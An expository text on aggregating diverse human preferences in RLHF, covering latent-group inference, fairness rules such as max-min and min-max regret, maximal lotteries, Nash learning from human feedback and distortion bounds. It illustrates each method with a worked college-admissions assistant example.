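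Chidambaram and colleagues recommend choosing the number of groups by testing each option on a validation set of detailed preferences from a small, diverse set of users. In their experiments, accuracy showed no trend as the number of groups increased. Reward margins either peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond four, so they chose four for both datasets. Four was correct for the opinion polls, but the personality data had three groups. Their validation data also came from each true group, which a developer who doesn't know the groups couldn't arrange.

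If tastes are continuous, no number of groups is correct. With more groups, each covers a narrower range of people and describes them slightly better. Using a criterion such as BIC to select the number will then tend to give more groups as the dataset grows, because more data make small improvements in fit detectable. The number selected would therefore depend on the size of the dataset as well as on the population.

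### Starting points and similar groups

EM can also give a poor answer even when the number of groups is right. As in the coffee experiment, groups that start with identical policies and equal shares would stay identical, because every annotator would get the same weight for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from k-means clusters. They also suggest starting from annotators' demographics or a language model's guesses.

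EM can reach different results from different starting points. Each full round makes the data at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that small changes don't improve, even when a much better one exists. Analysts with small models usually run EM many times and keep the best result. This takes a lot of compute when each run trains several language models, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open how stable EM is at this scale.

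Groups that mostly agree are the hardest to separate. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a study of inconsistent choices by individual language models. They used a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in which some choices are coin flips. They generated synthetic data from one, two, three or five groups, varying the correlation between the groups' scores from 0 to 0.8 and the average share of coin flips from 5% to 90%, and checked whether the fitting method recovered the original groups.

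The method succeeded in most conditions, but it failed when there were many groups with highly correlated scores, and when coin flips dominated, regardless of the number of groups. The typical error in a score was 0.01 in an example with one group and 0.31 in an example with five, where most of the error was in the two smallest groups. This is a concern for alignment because the small groups are often the ones a developer hopes to discover.

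Chawla and colleagues drew a new group for every comparison, so their method had no linked choices to use, and a developer with annotator IDs would have an advantage. But their task was easier in another way, because the synthetic data came from exactly the model they fitted, which real choices never do. Chatbot users also probably fall near the difficult end of the range, where groups' rewards are highly correlated, because nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and a clear paragraph to a confused one.

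### Clusters and social groups

A cluster that predicts choices well needn't correspond to a set of people with shared values. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and other high-status people who obeyed the law. Because the model drew a component for each vote, the 26% is a share of votes, not voters. About a quarter of the people could have always voted that way, or everyone could have done so about a quarter of the time.

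The same study shows that components can reflect mistakes. Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two US cities had the larger population. For four of the seven models, they found more than one component, although each dataset came from a single model and every question had a correct answer. One version of DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th largest city, third in two components and 41st in the main one. The researchers interpret this as consistent confusion about particular cities, but acknowledge that nobody has independently validated their components.

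In preference data, annotators who misread an instruction in the same way could form a cluster, as could people who always favour longer responses. If a cluster of the admissions company's annotators prefers grant information, it might consist of low-income students, but it might also contain parents comparing costs, or annotators who took "helpful" to mean "full of facts". A policy trained on their choices could suit all of them without the company knowing who they were. But to claim that the assistant served low-income students well, the company would have to ask at least some of the cluster's members about their income.

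## Turning inferred groups into one policy

To run one assistant for everyone, the admissions company needs a rule for combining the reward functions it has estimated for the groups it found. Reasonable rules produce different policies even when nobody disputes what the groups want.

### Average, max-min and min-max regret

In the example below, 80% of students are well off and 20% have low incomes. The assistant can give essay advice, summarize costs and aid, or discuss only the Pell Grant.

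| | Essay advice | Overview | Pell Grant response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for well-off students | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reward for low-income students | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Average reward | 8 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Lowest group reward | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest regret | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The company could maximise the average reward, weighting each group by its size. Essay advice then wins with an average of 8. Under a max-min rule, the company would instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group and choose the Pell Grant response, which gives every group at least 4.

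A group's regret is how much less reward it gets from a policy than from the policy that is best for it. Well-off students could get at most 10, so their regret under the overview is 3, and low-income students could get at most 5, so theirs is 2. A min-max regret rule selects the policy that makes the largest group regret as small as possible, which here is the overview.

A policy can also mix responses. Without the KL penalty, the best max-min policy writes the Pell Grant response 80% of the time and the overview 20%, which gives both groups an expected reward of 4.6. The best policy for min-max regret writes the overview 5/6 of the time and essay advice 1/6, which gives each group a regret of 2.5. Mixing never raises the average reward above that of the best single response.

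Maximising the average can favour a small group over the majority if the small group cares enough. Here it favours the majority, because the well-off students gain 6 from getting essay advice instead of the Pell Grant response, and they outnumber the smaller group four to one.

### Levels of reward that choices don't reveal

Adding 10 to each of the low-income students' rewards makes them 10, 13 and 15. Nobody's choices change, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between one person's rewards. But the lowest group rewards for the three responses become 10, 7 and 4, so max-min switches from the Pell Grant response to essay advice. The average for every response rises by 2, so their order stays the same. The regrets don't change, because the group's best reward also rises by 10.

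Max-min requires knowing which group is worse off, and choices between responses contain no information about that. A reward model fitted to a group's choices outputs definite numbers, but their zero point is an arbitrary result of initialization and training.

Shirali and colleagues turned this observation into a general result, Proposition 3.1 of their paper. They consider any rule $f$ that takes the groups' rewards for one response and returns a single score. The data are equally consistent with rewards $r_u$ and with $r_u + c_u$, where each group $u$ can have its own constant $c_u$. If the ranking of responses has to be the same for every choice of constants, then under mild conditions such as continuity, the rule must have the form

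$$f(r_1, \dots, r_H) = w_0 + \sum_{u} w_u r_u.$$

According to the proof, the difference between two responses' scores can depend only on the differences between their rewards. This gives the equation $\psi(a+b) = \psi(a) + \psi(b)$, whose only well-behaved solutions are linear. Strictly, a rule such as the exponential of a weighted sum would also pass the test, but it ranks responses in the same order as the sum.

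The proposition rules out max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together, but it doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer to count everyone equally and say that any other weighting needs a strong justification.

The result doesn't exclude min-max regret, even though regret isn't a weighted sum, because the proposition covers only rules that score a response using the rewards for that response alone. Regret also uses the reward of each group's favourite response. Shirali and colleagues note in a footnote that the Borda score gives a consistent order but also falls outside the proposition, because it depends on other responses. They blame that dependence for Borda's faults.

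Regret has a similar fault, because adding a response that the rule doesn't pick can change which one it does pick. Suppose the assistant could also write a line-by-line guide to the aid application, worth 10 to low-income students and 0 to well-off ones. The guide's largest regret is 10, so the rule doesn't pick it. But the best response for low-income students is now worth 10, so their regret rises from 2 to 7 for the overview and from 0 to 5 for the Pell Grant response. The largest regrets become 10 for essay advice, 7 for the overview and 6 for the Pell Grant response, so the rule now picks the Pell Grant response instead of the overview. Unlike the Borda score, regret depends only on which responses are possible, not on how often annotators saw them.

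Comparing regrets also requires a common scale. If low-income students answer less carefully, so that each reward gap has half its usual effect on their choices, the Bradley-Terry model will estimate their rewards as 0, 1.5 and 2.5. Their regret for essay advice appears to be 2.5 instead of 5, and essay advice replaces the overview as the min-max choice. Averages also depend on the scale, though in this example the same option still wins.

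Nash's bargaining rule avoids both problems. Zhong and coauthors studied it for RLHF, as Park and colleagues note. The rule subtracts each group's lowest reward before multiplying the groups' rewards together, so the products are $6 \times 0$ for essay advice, $3 \times 3$ for the overview and $0 \times 5$ for the Pell Grant response. The overview wins, and shifting or rescaling either group's rewards would not change that. But the result depends on each group's lowest reward, so adding a terrible response to the list can change it.

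A policymaker could accept the proposition and still owe disadvantaged people more. Shirali and colleagues allow for this in their conclusion, calling the choice of rule a social question and not purely a technical one. A weighted sum can express such a priority. The overview wins if the company raises the low-income students' weight from 20% to between 50% and 60%, and the Pell Grant response wins if the weight goes above 60%. Adding 10 to the group's rewards changes neither result.

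The company would have to know which group is disadvantaged, which requires facts from outside the choice data, such as incomes. With such facts it could also defend max-min, for example by measuring how many students in each group can eventually pay for college. The proposition limits what a developer can conclude from choices alone, but it doesn't determine what the developer owes to different people.

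### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought the max-min rule into chatbot training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They start with a result they call the impossibility of alignment with a single reward. If a group with population share $\eta$ chooses one response over another with a probability that differs by $\delta$ from everyone else's, the pooled win rate differs from the group's own by $(1-\eta)\delta$. For example, if 80% of people choose a response nine times in ten and 20% choose it one time in ten, the pooled win rate is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 points from the minority's.

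Chakraborty and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and show that this error carries over to the fitted reward and then to the policy. They derive a lower limit on how much a group loses compared with having a policy trained only for that group. The limit rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group, and no shared policy, including a max-min policy, could match the tailored policies of two groups that want different things. The theorem shows that pooling harms minorities more, but it doesn't show that a different rule would remove the harm.

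Their method first learns a reward model for each inferred group. It then maximises

$$\min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

At each iteration, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes one reinforcement-learning step to raise that reward. As it rises, another group may become the lowest, and the algorithm then targets that group.

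The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this was a mild test of how the rule divides losses between the groups.

The second experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, the figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The clustering step, applied to 60 simulated annotators split evenly between the groups, placed all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original Tulu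 2 by each group's standards. These are the results for one of three pairs of groups:

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Max-min training appears to have used the evenly split annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward for equal groups. In that comparison the second group's win rate rose by 8 points, and in the other two pairs it rose by 2 and 3 points. With only 50 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiments give clearer evidence that pooling fails a small group than that max-min training fixes the problem.

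### Rules between the average and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose between ignoring the worst-off group's position and caring about nothing else. Park and colleagues propose a family of rules with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of person $i$. At $\alpha = 0$, the rule is defined as the average. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, low rewards dominate the sum and the rule approaches the minimum.

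In the original admissions example, essay advice scores highest when $\alpha$ is above about −0.2. The overview scores highest between −0.2 and about −1.4, and the Pell Grant response scores highest below that. At $\alpha = -0.5$, essay advice scores 3.2, the overview 5.4 and the Pell Grant response 4.2.

Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms of social choice theory. One of them, the Pigou-Dalton principle, holds that moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one shouldn't make the outcome worse. Another, translation independence, requires the choice to stay the same when rewards shift. The rules satisfy it when everyone's rewards shift by the same amount, but choice data are also consistent with a different shift for each group. Proposition 3.1 therefore excludes every member of the family except the average. If we add 10 to the low-income students' rewards,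 essay advice wins at every $\alpha \le 0$.

Rules close to the minimum are also easy to manipulate. Park and colleagues describe annotators who report how strongly they favour each of two answers, as probabilities. One person reports 60% for the first answer, and everyone else reports 20%. The minimum rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to one third and two thirds. If the lone annotator exaggerates and reports 87% for the first answer, the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 0.13, and the first answer gets about 60%, as that annotator wanted, no matter how many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, which removes the incentive to lie. They suggest that a regulator could impose the charges, but few people would probably volunteer to annotate on those terms.

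### Min-max regret aggregation

Chidambaram and colleagues chose regret for the second half of their method, which combines the group policies from EM-DPO into one. Writing $\pi_k$ for the policy trained for group $k$, they define the group's regret under a shared policy $\pi$ as

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[r_k\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_k\big].$$

As in DPO, they replace each reward with $\tau \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the method needs no separate reward model.

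Minimising the largest regret directly would mean generating text from the shared policy throughout training and scoring it with every group's policy. The version they tested is cheaper:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Train the shared policy briefly with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by the weights of the groups that annotator probably belongs to.
3. Compute each group's regret and raise the weights of groups with large regrets.
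4. Repeat the last two steps, 20 times in their experiments.

Step 2 is still DPO on pooled choices, so by the Borda theorem it ranks responses by a Borda score that gives some annotators more weight than others. Changing the weights can shift the ranking towards a neglected group's preferences, but it may not produce the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Another version only finds the best odds for choosing among the group policies at random, without training a new policy. For the admissions company, it would write essay advice 55% of the time and the Pell Grant response 45% of the time, with a largest regret of 2.7. It could never write the overview, because neither group's policy would, so it can't match the best mixture's regret of 2.5.

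The researchers tested the lower-compute training method on the opinion-poll and personality data they had used for EM-DPO. The table shows the worst-off group's regret, so lower is better.

| Method | Opinion polls | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Standard DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among group policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On the opinion polls, the largest regret was 46% lower than with standard DPO. For the personality data, Chidambaram and colleagues write that their method did significantly better than both alternatives, "almost halving the regret values". That is accurate compared with random choice (a 45% reduction), but the reduction compared with standard DPO was only 17%, and one group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74.

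The personality figures cover four inferred groups, but the data contained three personalities, so the figures don't show how the worst-off real personality fared. The method also assumes that EM-DPO identified the groups correctly and found the best policy for each. On the opinion polls, three of the four groups had zero regret under the shared policy. Because the researchers set negative regrets to zero, this means the shared policy did at least as well for each of these groups as the group's own supposedly ideal policy, measured by the reward that policy implies. This can happen if the shared policy moved further from the reference model, or if the group policies weren't ideal.

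### Misassigned annotators

Clustering errors affect the three rules differently. Suppose an algorithm mistakenly places some well-off students in the low-income cluster, and these misplaced students make up 10% of the population and a third of the cluster. If the cluster's estimated rewards are the average of its members' rewards, the estimates are 3.3, 4.3 and 4.7 instead of 0, 3 and 5.

| Rule | Correct groups | After the error |
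|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Essay advice | Essay advice |
| Max-min | Pell Grant response | Overview |
| Min-max regret | Overview | Essay advice |

The average doesn't change in principle, because each student still counts once in any cluster. The other two rules are meant to protect the low-income students, but the error makes it harder to see how much those students dislike essay advice. In practice, the average can also shift a little, because a model fitted to a mixed cluster's choices doesn't learn the members' average reward exactly, for the same reasons that pooling fails in the whole population.

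The opposite error is to infer a group that doesn't exist. A spurious cluster containing 1% of annotators has 1% of the influence under the average rule, but under max-min it can determine the policy if its estimated rewards are the lowest. Under min-max regret, a cluster that seems indifferent has no influence, but one with strong apparent preferences can dominate, however few people it contains. Hard clustering tends to exaggerate preferences, as it did when it sorted the indifferent students into "formal" and "casual" camps.

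Park and colleagues give a theoretical limit on the harm from clustering when each cluster gets its own policy. The limit applies to the total loss across all annotators, so a small cluster could lose a great deal while the total stays within it.

### Robustness without named groups

A developer can try to protect minorities without identifying them, by asking how bad a response would look if the unhappy raters were more numerous than they seem. Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimization. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply it when the chatbot answers a prompt, with no retraining. The model writes several candidate responses, and the method picks the one with the highest robust value

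$$V = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big].$$

Here $P$ is the actual distribution of satisfaction scores $R$ across raters, and $Q$ is a reweighting of it. The minimum selects the least favourable reweighting, while the KL term penalises reweightings that are far from $P$. The right-hand side is the rule from Park and colleagues with $\alpha = -\beta$, so the same formula expresses both concern for the badly off and worry that the sampled raters are unrepresentative.

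With $\beta = 0.5$ in the admissions example, the least favourable reweighting makes low-income students 97% of the raters for essay advice, 65% for the overview and 13% for the Pell Grant response. The overview would then have the highest score. The company would need scores from a representative set of raters for each response, but it wouldn't need to know which raters had low incomes.

Few developers have several human scores for every candidate, so Zou and colleagues instead measure how much a reward model's score varies under small perturbations, and they compare this with disagreement among people. They report less disagreement and fewer very poor outcomes, with competitive average quality.

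The method can treat rating noise as if it came from a neglected minority. Zou and colleagues define satisfaction as a mixture of real differences in preference and evaluation errors, and a low score counts the same whichever produced it. Suppose everyone values a response at 6, but careless scoring turns half of the ratings into 2 and half into 10. With $\beta = 0.5$, the response's robust value is about 3.3, so it loses to a response that everyone consistently rates 4. The company would then give all its students a worse response to protect a minority that doesn't exist. Averaging several ratings from each person before applying the formula would reduce the problem.

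Noisy responses can also be penalised for a separate reason, because a few ratings may overstate their quality. Zou and colleagues derive a penalty for this, proportional to the spread of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. This penalty rightly shrinks as ratings accumulate, whereas a penalty meant to protect a minority should remain.

Because the formula reweights raters separately for each response, it also misses cases where the same people lose every time. Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding one to a single rater's scores may change it, so a rater who scores everything harshly looks like someone the chatbot serves badly.

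### What annotators' choices are for

The appropriate rule depends partly on why the developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that an annotator's choice can play.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. When this is the aim, dissent is mostly error, so the developer has no reason to give a minority extra weight, and a method that treats dissent as unreliability is appropriate.

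Under the evidence model, annotators provide information about something that doesn't depend on the designers. If they are judging a fact, such as whether a statement is true, a majority vote is often sensible. If the question is what the community finds offensive, the answer is the share of people on each side, which a majority vote would discard. Coyne adds that people in a particular position may foresee harms that others miss. The company might therefore need low-income students among its annotators, even if they are few.

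The authority model treats annotators like a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer because of who made them. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound. Most groups of paid annotators wouldn't meet these conditions. Who the annotators are also matters for the average rule, because an algorithm that infers group sizes from the data estimates each group's share of the annotators, which may be far from its share of the users.

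Coyne calls majority rule the usual way to settle disagreements under the authority model, and notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. Anonymous comparisons don't show whether the same people dissent on each question, so a developer can't use them to check that condition.

Coyne thinks different questions call for different roles and recommends dividing annotation into parts. The admissions company might extend its own judgment on legal compliance, collect evidence on whether a description of the Pell Grant is accurate, and let a representative sample of students decide how much space to give it. Coyne warns that when the roles are mixed, a developer may claim to follow the public while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

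### Personalizing instead of aggregating

If the company can tell its groups apart, it could give each one its own policy. Well-off students would get essay advice, low-income students would get the Pell Grant response, and nobody would have any regret. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, claiming that an aggregated reward serves an average user who may not exist and that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification tasks.

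Cost is a weaker objection to personalization than it used to be. Developers can store a user's preferences as a small adapter or as notes in the prompt, and Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of adapters from one graphics processor. But a model that knows what persuades a user can manipulate that user, and one that always agrees can confirm the user's mistakes. Developers may also have to infer private facts, such as family income, to personalize at all. Regulators would find it harder to audit a chatbot that behaves differently for each user.

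Gârbacea proposes personalizing within limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, while sensitive topics need safeguards and user control. Factual accuracy, safety and anything that could harm other people should stay the same for all users. People also disagree about what this common part should contain, so the company still needs an aggregation rule for the questions on which disagreement is likely to be most serious.

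Personalization also depends on recognising each user. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask about it, and a new user has no history to learn from. If the assistant mistakes a low-income student for a well-off one, the student gets essay advice and loses 5, instead of the 2 they would lose with the overview. For low-income students, personalization beats the shared overview only if the assistant recognises them more than 60% of the time.

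## Voting rules that use only pairwise win rates

To use the fairness rules and personalization methods in the last section, the admissions company must know or infer what different students want. If it has only anonymous votes, it often can't tell whether a neglected group exists. It can still choose how to combine the votes, because several voting rules need only win rates.

For any pair of responses, anonymous comparisons show only the share of people who chose each one. As Halpern and colleagues note, social choice theorists call a voting rule C2 if it uses only these shares, as Borda does. C1 rules, such as Copeland, use only which response won each pairwise majority vote.

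Plurality falls outside both classes because it counts first places. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. Every pairwise win rate is 50% in both populations, but nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half of the second does. Anonymous pairwise votes therefore can't determine the plurality winner, however many are collected.

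### Maximal lotteries

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a voting rule for chatbots can return probabilities over responses instead of a single winner. One such rule, the maximal lottery, dates from the 1960s. It starts from the margin between two responses, $M(a,b) = p(a,b) - p(b,a)$, where $p(a,b)$ is the win rate of $a$ over $b$.

Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name a response. A randomly chosen student picks the better of the two, and the player who named it takes a point from the other. The expected payoff is the margin. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for this game, which means a set of probabilities $\pi$ that at least breaks even against every response:

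$$\sum_{a} \pi(a)\, M(a,b) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } b.$$

If there is a Condorcet winner, the only such strategy is to choose it every time. The lottery therefore always picks essay advice for the five students in the earlier sections, whereas Borda picks the overview.

The lottery mixes responses when majorities run in a circle. Suppose 40% of students rank essay advice first, then the overview, then the Pell Grant response. Another 35% rank them overview, Pell Grant, essay advice, and the other 25% rank them Pell Grant, essay advice, overview. Essay advice beats the overview with 65% of the vote, the overview beats the Pell Grant response with 75%, and the Pell Grant response beats essay advice with 60%. The margins are:

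| | Against essay advice | Against overview | Against Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Overview | −0.30 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Pell Grant | +0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

The maximal lottery gives essay advice 50% of the time, the overview 20% and the Pell Grant response 30%. Its expected margin against the overview is $0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0$, and it also ties with the other two responses. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The overview has the highest Borda score here, with an average win rate of 55%, but the lowest probability in the lottery.

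*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares the two rules in a small experiment. Maura-Rivero and coauthors used 2,048 simulated comparisons among three colours to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the lottery method named each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. In another test, three of five simulated voters ranked blue first, but RLHF chose red. Removing green, which nobody ranked first, made RLHF switch to blue, while the lottery method chose blue in both cases. The experiment confirms that the training methods follow their voting rules, but it is weak evidence about ordinary chatbot use because it involved only three one-word answers and simulated voters.

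### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and coauthors proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in 2023. It plays the same game with whole policies in place of single responses. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, NLHF looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For one prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. In practice, the developer also applies a KL penalty to keep both players near the reference policy. The equilibrium policy then satisfies

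$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\, M(y,y')\Big).$$

This resembles the RLHF solution, except that a response's average margin over the policy's own output replaces a fixed reward. If essay advice beats grant information 80% to 20%, its margin is 0.6. An assistant that used to give both equally often would give essay advice 65% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 99.8% at $\tau = 0.1$.

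Nobody can list every response a chatbot might write, so developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play, training the policy against responses from its own earlier versions. This requires a model that predicts which of two responses people would choose. Because the model doesn't have to give each response a single score, it can represent a cycle of preferences, which a Bradley-Terry reward model can't.

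### Distortion

As an earlier section showed, different average rewards can produce the same win rates, so no rule that uses only win rates can always find the response with the highest average reward. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang ask how much average reward a developer could lose as a result.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose, and everyone has the same one. Each comparison comes from a new user. The distortion of a method $f$ is

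$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under } f},$$

as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it delivers half of what was possible.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

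$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when the number of responses is large. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in some populations even the best method secures only about 40% of the achievable average utility. Maximal lotteries achieve the bound exactly. RLHF without a KL constraint does worse, with a distortion somewhere between 3.5 and 6.4 at $\beta = 5$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | $D(\beta)$, achieved by maximal lotteries | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
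|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Careful annotators make the problem worse because they make fewer errors, and errors are the only sign of how strongly people feel. In the older theory of distortion, voters never err, and the distortion of every rule grows without limit as the number of options increases.

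The lower bound comes from a population like this one. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and the assistant could write 100 different responses, one of which explains the Pell Grant. About 2.5% of students give that response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 97.5% give it 0 and all the others 0.01. The small group votes for the grant response almost every time, and the large group votes against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every win rate is 50%. The grant response has an average utility of 0.025 and each of the others has 0.010, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it. A method that picks a response at random gets 40% of the grant response's average utility.

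Linking each user's comparisons could solve this problem, because a student who picks the grant response over one alternative would usually pick it over the next one too. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with several comparisons per user, the bound holds for any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every majority vote. Borda and maximal lotteries both satisfy this condition. To do better, a method would have to violate the condition or use the links between a user's comparisons.

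### Bounding the logistic curve with straight lines

If win rates were a linear function of utilities, a developer could infer average utilities directly from them, because the average of a linear function depends only on the averages of its inputs. The logistic curve isn't linear, but Gölz and colleagues bound it above and below with straight lines.

The curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is $L = 1/4$. For positive gaps it bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero. For negative gaps it lies below the straight line that joins its values at $-\beta$ and zero, whose slope is $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$. Since utilities are never negative, the two cases combine into one inequality. Averaging it over the population gives

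$$p(x,y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility.

By definition, the NLHF policy wins at least half the time against any available policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero, so the highest average utility is at most $L/\ell = D(\beta)$ times NLHF's. At $\beta = 5$, the slopes $L$ and $\ell$ are 0.25 and 0.099, which gives a ratio of about 2.5.

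The proof for Borda has to use the inequality twice because the Borda winner beats a typical response from the data on average but may lose to the best response. The proof uses it once to compare the winner with the typical response and once to compare the typical response with the best, which squares the factor.

### Distortion near a reference policy

Developers keep the trained policy near a reference policy, so Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy inside the same KL limit. NLHF's guarantee is the same for any reference policy, KL limit, or way of sampling comparison pairs. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it is unbounded if the developer doesn't sample the two responses in a pair independently.

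The problem arises when the responses annotators compared differ from those the model being trained writes. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and the annotated responses came from an old version of the assistant that gave essay advice 99% of the time. Of the students, 97% give essay advice a utility of 1, the overview 0.2 and the Pell Grant response 0. The other 3% give the Pell Grant response 1 and everything else 0. The overview and the Pell Grant response are compared almost entirely with essay advice. The Pell Grant response wins 3.6% of those comparisons and the overview wins 3.2%, so the pooled reward ranks the Pell Grant response above the overview.

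Now suppose the new model writes the Pell Grant response and the overview equally often and almost never gives essay advice. A KL limit of $\ln 2$ lets training turn an even split into a single response, but it doesn't let a very rare response become common. RLHF chooses the Pell Grant response, even though its average utility is 0.03 and the overview's is 0.19. NLHF uses the direct comparison between the two, so it chooses the overview, which wins 71% of the vote.

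Sampling the compared responses from the reference policy itself would rule out this mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. They also point out that Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes, so its top-ranked model may not have the highest average utility. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could make this problem worse.

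### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A worst-case bound is weak evidence of how a method performs on typical questions. The lower bound here relies on an unusual population in which nearly everyone is almost indifferent between all the responses. When Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from Pew surveys, the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average reward on most questions.

A method with a better guarantee can also do worse on a particular population. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and the five students have these utilities:

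| | Essay advice | Overview | Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-off students | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two low-income students | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Essay advice beats the overview with 53% of the vote and beats the Pell Grant response with 61%, so NLHF without a KL penalty always gives essay advice. Standard training picks the overview, which has the highest average. The bound is a reason to prefer NLHF when a developer knows nothing about the population, but it doesn't show which method will satisfy more people.

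The bound also depends on putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1. As the previous section explained, choices alone can't show whether one person's best response is worth as much as another's.

### Average utility and minorities

A method can achieve the highest possible average utility and still give a minority nothing. Suppose 80% of students value essay advice at 1 and grant information at 0.4, while the other 20%, who are low-income, value them at 0 and 1. Essay advice has the higher average utility, 0.80 against 0.52, and wins the majority vote, so NLHF without a penalty gives essay advice every time and low-income students get a utility of zero. Maximal lotteries mix responses when majorities form a cycle, but they give no probability to the response that loses a simple majority vote.

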